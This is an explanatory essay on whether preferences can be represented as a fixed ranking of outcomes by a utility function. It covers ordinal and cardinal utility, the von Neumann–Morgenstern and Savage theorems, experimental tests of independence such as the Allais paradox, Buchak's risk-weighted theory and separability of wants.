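# Utility functions as a representation of preferences: can values be treated as a fixed ranking of outcomes?

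## What it means to represent preferences by a utility function

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, giving the higher number to the preferred outcome. Economists use such functions to model how people buy, save and gamble, and philosophers use them to state what makes a choice rational. For example, suppose Marta has a free week and prefers visiting a Greek island to hiking in Norway, and hiking in Norway to staying home. If we assign 3 to Greece, 2 to Norway and 1 to home, the numbers match all her preferences. The numbers 100, 2 and −40 work equally well, because only their order matters here. The first set is therefore not evidence that Marta likes Greece three times as much as home, nor is the second evidence that she dreads staying home.

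### Outcomes, preferences and rankings

An outcome is a way things could turn out, in as much detail as the agent cares about. An option is something the agent can pick. Options differ from outcomes whenever the agent does not control everything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone who takes an umbrella ends up dry and encumbered whatever the weather, but leaving it at home has two possible outcomes, because the person ends up wet if it rains and dry and unencumbered if it does not. People care about what they can get out of the things on offer, though they often talk as if they ranked the things themselves. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person whose preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter.

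A preference is a comparison that belongs to someone. "Greece is good" compares nothing, and "Greece is better than Norway", as an impersonal verdict, belongs to nobody in particular. The preference relation is the full list of an agent's pairwise comparisons, each of the form "A is at least as good as B", or A ≽ B for short. Logicians usually start from this relation because they can define the others with it:

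- Marta strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- She is indifferent between A and B (A ∼ B) when both hold.

Being indifferent between two outcomes means judging them equal, which differs from having no judgment about how they compare. A ranking is a preference relation that is complete and transitive, so all outcomes stand in one order, with ties allowed. A utility function u represents the ranking if, for all outcomes A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

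The numbers add no information to the ranking, but they express it more compactly. Twenty holidays make 190 pairs to compare, and twenty numbers give the order of every pair. Economists want the numbers mainly because they make it possible to use the mathematics of maximisation.

### From pleasure to preference

For a long time, "utility" meant something different. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham defined it as the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". He held that a thing serves a person's interest when it adds to "the sum total of his pleasures", which requires pleasures to come in amounts. On this view, Marta prefers Greece because it would give her more pleasure, and her preference merely reflects a quantity that was already there.

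Mathematicians had applied a similar quantity to gambling some decades earlier. Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that in 1728 Gabriel Cramer considered a coin-tossing game with an infinite average payoff, for which no sensible person would pay a fortune. Cramer argued that people value money by the use they can make of it, so a hundred million gives more satisfaction than ten million, but not ten times as much. If satisfaction grows only with the square root of the amount of money, the average satisfaction from the game is finite. This average is calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and decision theorists now call it the expected utility.

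Around 1900 the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and that social scientists should therefore confine themselves to comparisons of better and worse. Preference became the basic notion, and utility became what *Ordinal Utility*, a study of Pareto's work and its reception, calls "a numerical index" of preference. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further. They wanted to rid economics of cardinal utility, in which the relative size of the gaps between numbers carries meaning, and keep ordinal utility, in which only the order does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still regarded preferences as real evaluations in the minds of people who act with a purpose.

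The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter again when choices involve risk. Moscati imagines a lottery ticket that costs five euros and carries a one in 10,000 chance of a holiday in Greece. He gives the holiday a utility of 60,000 and the loss of five euros a utility of −7, so the ticket has an expected utility of about −1. If keeping the money has a utility of 0, the ticket is not worth buying. If the holiday's utility is instead 600,000, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the ticket's expected utility rises to about 53 and it is worth buying. An ordinal function therefore cannot settle choices under risk. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to determine the gaps without measuring pleasure. They derived them from the agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each.

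Moscati (2013), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, dates the arrival of the modern notion of cardinal utility to the years 1909 to 1944, in the middle of the shift to ordinal utility. He disputes the chronology that textbooks tend to give, in which the economists of the 1870s were the original cardinalists and later economists retreated to ordinal utility. If he is right, the modern notion developed during the movement that made preference fundamental, and was not carried over from the earlier view of utility as measurable pleasure.

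The change reversed the order of explanation. Bentham would say that Marta prefers Greece because it has more utility, whereas since Pareto, Greece is assigned the higher utility because she prefers it. In this later sense, saying that she chose Greece because its utility was higher explains no more than saying that she preferred it. The number also need not reflect enjoyment or self-interest. If Marta would rather stay at home and look after her sick father, that week at home gets the highest number, even if she expects to be miserable.

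### What "has a utility function" can mean

The claim that an agent has a utility function can be descriptive, normative or mechanistic. The descriptive claim is that the agent's choices match those of someone who maximises a certain function. The normative claim is that a rational agent's choices ought to fit such a function, so a poor fit counts against the agent rather than the theory. The mechanistic claim is that the agent contains something that stores or computes the function's values, and that its choices result from this.

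Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose Marta always books the cheapest holiday on the page. A function that assigns each holiday the negative of its price describes her choices perfectly, even though she only sorts the list by price and clicks the first result. Conversely, a booking program could contain an explicit scoring formula and still choose erratically because it misreads the prices. The normative claim is also independent of the other two. Moscati gives the example of a man who agrees that buying a lottery ticket is not sensible, and then buys it.

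A record of choices can support the descriptive claim, but it gives much weaker support to the mechanistic one, which needs evidence about what goes on inside the agent. Researchers disagree sharply about what goes on there. Moscati reports in *Measuring Utility* that some neuroeconomists think utility has a precise neural correlate, the firing rate of a specific population of neurons, while some behavioural economists have concluded that preferences depend so heavily on how they are elicited that they cannot be measured at all. Psychologists in the tradition of Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer model decisions as the application of simple rules of thumb, without including preferences in the model. Moscati himself considers expected utility theory an "as-if" model, and he thinks the same of prospect theory, its best-known rival, whose advocates present it as psychologically more realistic.

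Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers tend to treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists tend to treat them as mere representations of preference. He argues that the realist reading is better for describing people, but that normative uses cannot do without the representational one. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems, the proofs that preferences meeting stated conditions can be described by a utility function, cannot ground either the descriptive or the normative use of decision theory. They have a point at least about mechanism, because a proof that some function fits Marta's choices applies just as well if she sorts by price. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, makes the same distinction for probabilities, between those who regard them as constructions out of preferences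 and those who regard them as a real quantity that helps to cause preferences.

### Preference and choice

The word "preference" has a similar ambiguity. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer still defend this approach, holding that to prefer x to y is simply to be someone who would choose x over y if given the opportunity. Economists who work this way need choices to be consistent, and they often test for this with the weak axiom of revealed preference. If Marta chooses Greece when Norway is available, she should not choose Norway and reject Greece from any other menu that contains both.

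The opposing camp takes preferences to be mental states, which choices express more or less well. *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (Moscati, 2021) collects its objections to equating preference with choice. One is that choices also depend on beliefs, so many combinations of preference and belief can lead to the same choice. If Marta books Norway, she may prefer Norway, or she may prefer Greece but believe that the ferries are on strike. Another is that people have preferences over things they cannot choose. Marta can choose to enter a lottery but not to win it, yet she prefers winning. A third is that people can choose wrongly through inattention or inexperience, so their choices reflect both preference and error.

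Johanna Thoma gives the mildest version of a reasonable defense of treating preference as choice. She grants that theorists must describe the options as the agent sees them, but argues that the approach otherwise spares economists from commitments about psychological processes they know little about. Moscati accepts this benefit but objects that she leaves out the drawback, since those processes matter most where people systematically violate the theory. That seems to be the right objection. An economist forecasting demand for ferry tickets can ignore what Marta was thinking, but anyone who wants to know whether her values form a stable ranking cannot.

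Francesco Guala takes a position in between. He treats a preference as a disposition to choose a certain way given certain circumstances and beliefs, and leaves open what causes it. The cause is mostly psychological in a person and something else in a committee, a jellyfish or a robot, so the term "preference" can apply to all of them without implying that they all have minds.

### Slips and real inconsistencies

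Error creates a practical problem because a mistake and an incoherent preference can produce the same choices. Suppose a friend asks Marta ten times whether she would rather go to Greece or Norway, and she answers Greece nine times. A ranking with an occasional mistake easily explains her answers. But if she always picks Greece over Norway, Norway over home, and home over Greece, no ranking produces that pattern, and dismissing it as noise would avoid the problem.

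One round of questions cannot distinguish cyclic preferences from mistakes in answering. Suppose Marta consistently ranks three options, with Greece first and home last, but answers each of the three pairwise questions wrongly with probability e, independently of the others. Her answers form a cycle if she errs only on Greece against home, which has probability e(1−e)², or if she gets that question right and errs on both of the others, which has probability e²(1−e). The total probability is e(1−e). With an error rate of 10 per cent, 9 per cent of people with consistent preferences would give cyclic answers.

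If the friend asks each question five times and keeps the majority answer, the rate of false cycles falls below 1 per cent, and the chance of detecting a real cycle rises from 73 per cent to about 97 per cent. Both improvements require the errors to be independent. If Marta has misread the price of the Greek hotel, she will make the same mistake all five times, and if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the other four add very little information.

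### What a fixed ranking assumes

For a finite set of outcomes, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee that some utility function exists. To speak of *a fixed ranking of outcomes* is to assume more than that:

- One can describe each outcome apart from the choice in which it appears, so that "a week in Greece" names the same thing whatever else is on offer.
- Of any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness).
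- If A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity).
- The agent's preference between two outcomes stays the same whatever the wording of the question, the method of asking or the other options available.
- The ranking lasts, so that the agent who chooses next spring has the same one as the agent who chose in August.

The two informal pictures of values are the preference basket, a collection of separate wants that need not form a single ranking, and the utility vault, a fixed store inside the agent that it consults whenever it chooses.

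## The theorems that turn a ranking into numbers

A complete and transitive preference relation over finitely many outcomes has a utility function, and the proof takes only a few lines. One such function assigns each outcome the number of outcomes it beats, where A beats C if the agent strictly prefers A to C. For Marta, Greece beats Norway and home, Norway beats home, and home beats nothing, so the numbers are 2, 1 and 0. If she adds a week in Scotland and likes it exactly as much as Norway, Greece rises to 3, and Norway and Scotland both get 1.

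The count works for every ranking. Suppose A ≽ B. By transitivity, A beats everything B beats, so A's number is at least as high as B's. Now suppose A ≽ B does not hold. Then B ≻ A by completeness, so B beats A as well as everything A beats, and B's number is strictly higher. Therefore u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B, which means u represents the preferences.

Both conditions are also necessary. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if one number is at least as large as a second, and the second at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third. Any preferences that match a set of numbers must therefore be complete and transitive. If Marta preferred Greece to Norway, Norway to home and home to Greece, each option would beat exactly one other, so the count would be 1 for all three, as if she were indifferent between them.

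### Infinitely many outcomes

Counting fails when an outcome beats infinitely many others. If the outcomes can be put in a numbered list, weights solve the problem. An outcome gets 1/2 for beating the first outcome on the list, 1/4 for beating the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. No total exceeds 1, and the argument for the finite case still works. But no numbered list contains all the real numbers, and economists usually treat amounts of money, time or sunshine as real numbers.

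In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that if preferences over bundles of goods, in any non-negative amounts, are complete, transitive and continuous, then a continuous utility function represents them. Continuity, the added condition, means that preferences do not jump. If a series of bundles closes in on a bundle x, and every bundle in the series is at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as y too. Likewise, if every bundle in the series is at most as good as y, so is x. The theorem also covers many other sets of options. Debreu's first proof had a gap, which he later repaired.

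Suppose Marta cares only about hours of sunshine and euros left over, and always wants more of both. Any holiday can be compared with bundles that contain equal amounts of each, such as one hour and one euro, or 2.5 hours and 2.5 euros. The lowest bundle, with zero of each, is no better than the holiday, and a high enough one is no worse. Continuity means that her preferences do not jump as the amounts increase, so one of these bundles must be exactly as good as the holiday. The amount in that bundle can serve as the holiday's utility.

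A lexicographic order has no such point. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only to separate words that begin alike. Suppose Marta ranks holidays by hours of sunshine, x, and looks at the euros left over, y, only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, yet no real-valued function represents them. The proof assumes that some function u does, and derives a contradiction:

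1. For every x, the extra euro breaks the tie, so u(x, 1) > u(x, 0). Between two different real numbers there is always a fraction. Choose one between these two and call it q(x).
2. If x′ is greater than x, Marta prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), however small the difference in sunshine. The gap that belongs to x′ therefore lies entirely above the gap that belongs to x, and q(x′) > q(x).
3. Every amount of sunshine thus has a fraction of its own. But one can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, and one cannot do that with all the real numbers, so there are not enough fractions.

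This ranking is not continuous. A holiday with slightly more sunshine than x and no money left over beats (x, 1) however small the extra sunshine, but it loses once the extra is zero. Continuity is one way to meet the general requirement, which is that there must be a countable set of outcomes such that, whenever A ≻ B, some member of the set is at least as good as B and no better than A.

This difficulty matters less in practice. If Marta counts sunshine in whole minutes and never has more than 9,999 whole euros left over, the formula 10,000x + y represents her lexicographic order perfectly. Still, the example shows that a ranking does not guarantee a utility function without an extra assumption.

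### How much the numbers mean

If u represents a ranking, so does any function produced by an order-preserving change to u, such as doubling all the numbers, cubing them or stretching only the top half of the scale. Conversely, any two functions that represent the same ranking differ only by such a change. A statement about the numbers therefore describes the agent only if it stays true under all these changes. "Greece has a higher number than Norway" does stay true, but some order-preserving changes can make "Greece is further above Norway than Norway is above home" false.

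Comparisons of averages fail it too, which is why an ordinal function could not settle whether Moscati's lottery ticket was worth buying.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution was to start from preferences over lotteries, with the outcomes themselves as lotteries that have only one possible result. Write pL + (1 − p)N for a lottery that gives lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. In their modern form, the four axioms are:

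- **Completeness.** For any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- **Transitivity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity.** If L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- **Independence.** For any lottery N and any p greater than 0 and at most 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.

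The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u.

Continuity implies that some gamble between two euros and death is exactly as good as one euro for certain. Although this can look absurd, people cross a busy road to save a euro, so they evidently accept some tiny probability of death for a small gain. Someone who gave survival absolute priority would again have a lexicographic order, here with only three outcomes.

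The proof builds the function on a scale set by the best and worst outcomes. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, with A the best, C the worst, and A ≻ C.

First, independence implies that a gamble on A or C gets better as the chance of A increases. Second, continuity implies that for each outcome X, some probability of A makes the gamble exactly as good as X. There can be only one such probability, because a higher chance of A would make the gamble better than X. Let this probability be u(X), so that u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

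Third, each outcome in any lottery can be replaced with the gamble on A or C that is exactly as good. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement. The resulting lottery has only A and C as outcomes, and its chance of A is p₁u(X₁) + p₂u(X₂) + …, where p₁ is the original probability of X₁, and so on. That sum is the expected utility of the original lottery. Since a higher chance of A is always better, the agent ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

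Suppose Marta finds Norway (B) exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of Greece (A) and a 30 per cent chance of staying home (C). If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.7. An even gamble between Greece and home has an expected utility of 0.5, so she prefers Norway. If we multiply every utility by 50 and add 10, A, B and C get 60, 45 and 10. The gamble now has an expected utility of 35, which is still less than Norway's 45, so she still prefers Norway.

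The theorem allows only changes of this form, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Any other function v whose expected value ranks Marta's lotteries correctly must give Norway the same value as its equivalent gamble, 0.7v(A) + 0.3v(C), and the same reasoning fixes the value of every other outcome once v(A) and v(C) are chosen. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the ratio of 45 to 10 has no meaning, but Norway lies 70 per cent of the way from home to Greece on every scale the theorem allows.

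Jonas also prefers Greece to Norway and Norway to home, but he finds Norway only as good as a 30 per cent chance of Greece and a 70 per cent chance of home. His utilities are therefore 1, 0.3 and 0. He prefers the even gamble between Greece and home, with an expected utility of 0.5, to Norway, at 0.3. Marta ranks the three outcomes the same way but prefers Norway to the gamble. A fixed ranking of outcomes therefore does not determine choice under risk, which also requires a ranking of lotteries.

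We can't tell from these numbers whether Marta likes Norway more than Jonas does, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Comparing people requires a further assumption. We also can't tell from the 0.7 whether Marta is very fond of Norway or merely dislikes taking chances with her holiday. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

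### Savage and unknown probabilities

All of this takes the probabilities as given. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson uses "risk" only for choices in which the person knows the probabilities or thinks it suitable to act as if she did, and calls the rest "uncertainty". The statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem for choices under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Suppose Marta would rather have "Greece if the ferry workers strike, home if they do not" than "home if they strike, Greece if they do not". Since the prizes are the same, she must think a strike more likely than not. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, she maximises expected utility relative to exactly one probability assignment and a utility function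 that is unique except for its zero point and unit. The theorem therefore derives both beliefs and values from a single list of preferences. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, plays the same role as independence. It says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome does not change which act is better.

How much this adds is open to dispute. In *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online discussion about AI safety, one participant objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot explain why an agent would use probabilities, because it assumes them. Another replies that one well-understood source of chance, such as a coin with a long record of fair tosses, is enough to measure the probabilities of other events. Suppose one lottery gives Marta a 60 per cent chance of Greece and otherwise home, and another gives her Greece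 if there is a strike and home if there is not. If she is indifferent between them, she gives a strike a probability of 60 per cent. The reply works for an agent that already treats the strike as a lottery, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to do so.

### Testing independence

Experimenters have studied independence more than the other three axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais asked his readers to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He then asked them to choose between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first question and the chance of 500 million in the second, and no utility function is consistent with both choices.

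In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried versions with smaller sums. The sums were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family had a net income of about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Chose safer | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 82% | 18% |
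| 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 17% | 83% |
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 65% |

We can derive the contradiction for the 2,400 and 2,500 questions by setting u(0) = 0. Preferring the certain 2,400 means that u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400). Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500). But preferring the 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to the 34 per cent chance of 2,400 means the opposite, that 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400). Both options in the first question contain a 66 per cent chance of 2,400, and the second question replaces it with a 66 per cent chance of nothing. Economists call this kind of reversal the common consequence effect.

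In the first question, choosing the certain 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 means that u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). In the second, choosing a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 means that 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), and multiplying by four gives the opposite inequality, 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000). This reversal, called the common ratio effect, violates independence, which requires the same choice in both questions because the second offers each option from the first with a probability of one quarter, and nothing otherwise.

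### How robust the violations are

These results helped persuade many economists to develop alternatives to expected utility. But Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, call the common consequence effect "a fragile empirical finding". In 38 of the 81 experiments they reanalysed, people violated independence mainly in the direction Allais described. In 27 there was no systematic violation, and in 16 most violations went the other way. Their survey of the common ratio effect, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), found that 85 of 143 designs produced the standard effect, 43 produced none and 15 produced the reverse.

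People's choices depend heavily on how the lotteries are presented. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk with hypothetical millions of dollars, 44 per cent of 236 people made Allais's pair of choices and 7 per cent made the reverse pair. When Conlisk presented the same lotteries in three steps to another 212 people, only 11 per cent made Allais's choices and 17 per cent made the reverse pair. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that breaking a lottery into steps makes the question easier and so reduces mistakes. People's preferences may also depend on how they picture the lottery, and the choices alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

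The stakes and the exact probabilities matter too. At low stakes, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller found that at most 8 per cent of laboratory participants violated independence in either direction. In Allais's own example, the riskier option takes an 11 per cent probability from the middle prize and moves nearly all of it to the top prize. When experimenters instead split that probability about evenly between the top prize and nothing, reverse violations are often more common. In one such design by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, 56 per cent of people made the reverse choices and only 3 per cent made Allais's. The evidence that real money makes a difference is weaker than it looks. In the manuscript version of their analysis, which includes 83 experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that hypothetical payment raises the probability of Allais's pattern by about 10 percentage points.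 The standard error is about 6 points once they allow for similarities between experiments in the same article, so the true effect could be zero.

Random error is another possible explanation. Suppose someone maximises expected utility but judges each option with some error, and she picks a certain 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 four times out of five. If both chances of winning are divided by four, so is the difference in expected utility, but the errors stay the same size. If the errors follow a bell curve, she picks the safer option only about 58 per cent of the time. A researcher who merely compares the two rates would report a common ratio effect even though her preferences satisfy independence.

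To avoid this bias, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues used valuations instead of choices in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). They asked people what certain sum would be as good as a risky prize, and then what sum would be as good if the chances of getting the sum and the prize were both scaled down by the same factor. An expected-utility maximiser who makes no errors gives the same sum both times. They found no systematic common ratio preference among 900 participants.

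In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) object that valuations are also biased. If utility is not proportional to money, errors that cancel out in utility do not cancel out in money, and the distortion differs between the two questions. They propose counting an effect only when the majority switches sides, because under a wide range of error models, errors can pull an 80 per cent majority down towards 50 per cent but not below it. By this standard, 41 per cent of the 143 designs in the 2023 survey show the common ratio effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, both figures are 10 per cent.

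Errors alone can produce even a switch of majority. Kahneman and Tversky's 80 and 35 per cent could come from a population in which everyone satisfies independence. Suppose 60 per cent prefer the safer option in both questions, always choose it in the first and answer the second at random. The other 40 per cent prefer the riskier option in both, answer the first at random and make a mistake in the second one time in eight. Then 60 + 20 = 80 per cent choose the certain 3,000, and 30 + 5 = 35 per cent choose the smaller chance of 3,000. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that tolerates any such mixture hardly ever detects a real violation. They simulated choices by agents who follow prospect theory and so violate independence. The lenient test detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 cases, and the majority test in 9,727. Their reply seems persuasive for the 3,000 and 4,000 questions,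 because the alternative requires each group to guess on one particular question and not on the other. It does not show that the effect is general. Echenique and Tserenjigmid themselves show that even a prospect-theory agent reverses its choice for only about one in ten arbitrary combinations of prizes and probabilities.

The largest recent experiment supports this more limited conclusion. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. Both effects appeared near the classic values. Across much of the rest of the range, the common ratio effect was modest and the common consequence effect was strongly reversed. People also tended to value a blend of a certain sum and a gamble more highly than independence allows, given how they valued the two separately. The leading alternatives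 to expected utility do not predict this combination of results either. It was the most common pattern among individuals but accounted for only 15 per cent of observations, and the paper attributes about half of the variation in people's valuations to real differences in preference rather than noise. Independence is therefore false as a general description of people, but no single rival formula describes everyone.

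### Can a rational person violate independence?

Allais meant his example as an argument about rationality, but decision theorists later used it mostly as evidence about behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, normative decision theory gives only a minimal account of rationality, concerned with how a person's attitudes fit together and not with whether her desires are appropriate. The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts that aim but argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that the attitudes behind Allais's choices can fit together.

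Expected utility theory has two ingredients, the person's probabilities and her utilities. Buchak adds a risk function r, which determines how much weight the person gives to a chance of doing better than the worst case. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. The value of a gamble that gives a good outcome G with probability p, and a bad outcome D otherwise, is

u(D) + r(p) × (u(G) − u(D)).

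With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst one and adds each further improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the person is cautious for reasons independent of how much she values money.

Let r(p) = (p + p²)/2, and let utility equal the amount of money. An 80 per cent chance of 4,000 then has the value 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880, less than the certain 3,000. But a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 has the value 0.12 × 4,000 = 480, and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 only about 469. The same function also yields the common choices in the 2,400 and 2,500 questions, with values of 2,400 against about 2,386 in one and about 549 against 547 in the other. A person with these attitudes still has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries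 and a utility function over outcomes, but no utility function has an *expected* value that gives that ranking.

Buchak argues that this should be allowed because people have to decide how to pursue their ends as well as what ends to have. One person may care most about keeping things from going too badly, while another will give up some of that security for a chance of something excellent. Expected utility theory doesn't represent this attitude separately, so it has to treat it as part of the value of the outcomes. If Marta weighs risk by the function above, her indifference between Norway and a 70 per cent chance of Greece gives Norway a utility of r(0.7) = 0.595 rather than 0.7. The difference reflects her caution. The von Neumann–Morgenstern number correctly measures her values only if she satisfies independence.

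One reply is to keep independence and describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain 3,000 may be worse than getting nothing when that was likely anyway, because it brings regret. If these are different outcomes, the choices in the table do not conflict. Buchak answers that a cautious person need not expect any regret. The person objects to the spread of possible results as a whole, which is not part of any single result.

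Choices made in stages cause more trouble for Buchak. Suppose Marta weighs risk by the function above and enters a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending immediately and leaving her with nothing. If it continues, she chooses between a certain 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Beforehand, she values planning to gamble at 480 and planning to take the certain sum at 469, so she prefers to gamble. But if the game continues, she will prefer the certain sum. At the start she would therefore pay up to 11 pounds for a device that forces her to gamble later. Yet whatever happens, she would end up richer by keeping the money and carrying out her plan. R. A. Briggs's *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) shows more generally that risk-weighted preferences can lead people to adopt one strategy when another available strategy has a better result in every state of the world.

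Marta could avoid the fee by resolving to gamble and sticking to it, though she will have to act against her preference when the time comes. Or she could foresee that she will take the certain sum and plan accordingly. In that case she would rather choose before learning whether the game continues, and so would turn down free information. Buchak accepts that a risk-weighted agent may reasonably do this. Defenders of expected utility consider it a serious defect, because free information never makes a decision worse in expectation for someone who satisfies their axioms.

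A participant in *What are we assuming about utility functions?* raises a different doubt, that such arguments establish a loss only if everyone agrees on the probabilities, because someone who expects different odds may have good reason to pay. This limits what an outsider can prove about Marta, but it does not help her here, since the conflict arises from her own probabilities.

Kahneman and Tversky also tried this two-stage game, and asked people to commit to a choice before it began. Of 141 participants, 78 per cent chose the certain 3,000, although the overall chances were the same as in the question where 65 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000. Buchak's formula, applied to the overall chances, ranks the chance of 4,000 higher. So even if the formula describes a rational attitude to risk, it does not justify the choice most of these people made.

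Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg (2017), in *Risk Writ Large*, question whether the formula supports Allais's choices at all. Buchak's theory applies to a person's prospects as a whole, and someone who accepts a certain 3,000 still does not know how the rest of her life will go, so the "certain" option is not really certain. Thoma and Weisberg show that, on one natural way of including this background uncertainty, the model from Buchak's book yields risk-seeking preferences in Allais's example. Buchak can avoid the result by treating each gamble in isolation, but she must then explain why a rational person would ignore the other risks she faces.

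## Whether an agent carries its values as a collection or a fixed store

"Preference basket" and "utility vault" are not standard terms in decision theory. A basket would be a collection of separate wants, which for Marta might include sunshine, new scenery and money left over, while a vault would hold a settled value for every outcome. The theorems start from a ranking of whole outcomes and leave open whether separate wants produced that ranking and whether the resulting numbers exist anywhere inside her.

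### From separate wants to one ranking

Economists also speak of baskets, but they mean baskets of goods, such as four apples and two bananas, which a shopper ranks against one another. A preference basket contains the wants that lead her to rank them as she does. The number of baskets of goods she faces does not depend on how many wants she has, so a shopper with a single want can face thousands.

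The simplest way to turn wants into a ranking of outcomes is to score each want, then add up the scores of the wants each outcome satisfies. Suppose Marta is choosing a holiday and gives 3 points for sunshine, 2 for new scenery and 1 for low cost. Greece offers sunshine and new scenery, so it gets 5. Norway offers only new scenery and gets 2, and staying home is only cheap and gets 1. This method works only if sunshine is worth 3 points whatever else the holiday offers.

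Decision theorists call the underlying condition separability, or preferential independence. In *Separability*, Weirich (2015) defines a group of features as separable from the others if, however we fix the others, the group's possible values rank in the same order as the wholes that contain them. His example is a diner who prefers ham sandwiches to beef, with or without cheese, and prefers either kind with cheese. Cheese is separable from meat because adding it improves the sandwich whichever meat is inside. If the utility of a whole is the sum of the utilities of its parts, every group of parts is separable from the rest, since raising one part's utility raises the total.

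The converse is harder to prove. In 1960 Debreu showed that it holds when the features vary continuously, at least three of them matter, and every group of features is separable from the others. If the preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, represents them. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman reduced the number of groups one has to check by proving that when two overlapping groups are separable, other groups must be separable too. Suppose Marta cares about sunshine, food and money. If sunshine and food together are separable from money, and food and money together are separable from sunshine, then sunshine and money together are separable from food.

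With only two features, separability does not guarantee that utility is a sum of one function for each feature. The trade-offs between the features must also be consistent with each other. Suppose Marta finds 5 hours of sunshine and 200 euros exactly as good as 6 hours and 100 euros, and 6 hours and 300 euros exactly as good as 7 hours and 200 euros. If her utility is such a sum, she must also find 5 hours and 300 euros exactly as good as 7 hours and 100 euros. Her preferences could violate this requirement even if she always wants more of both.

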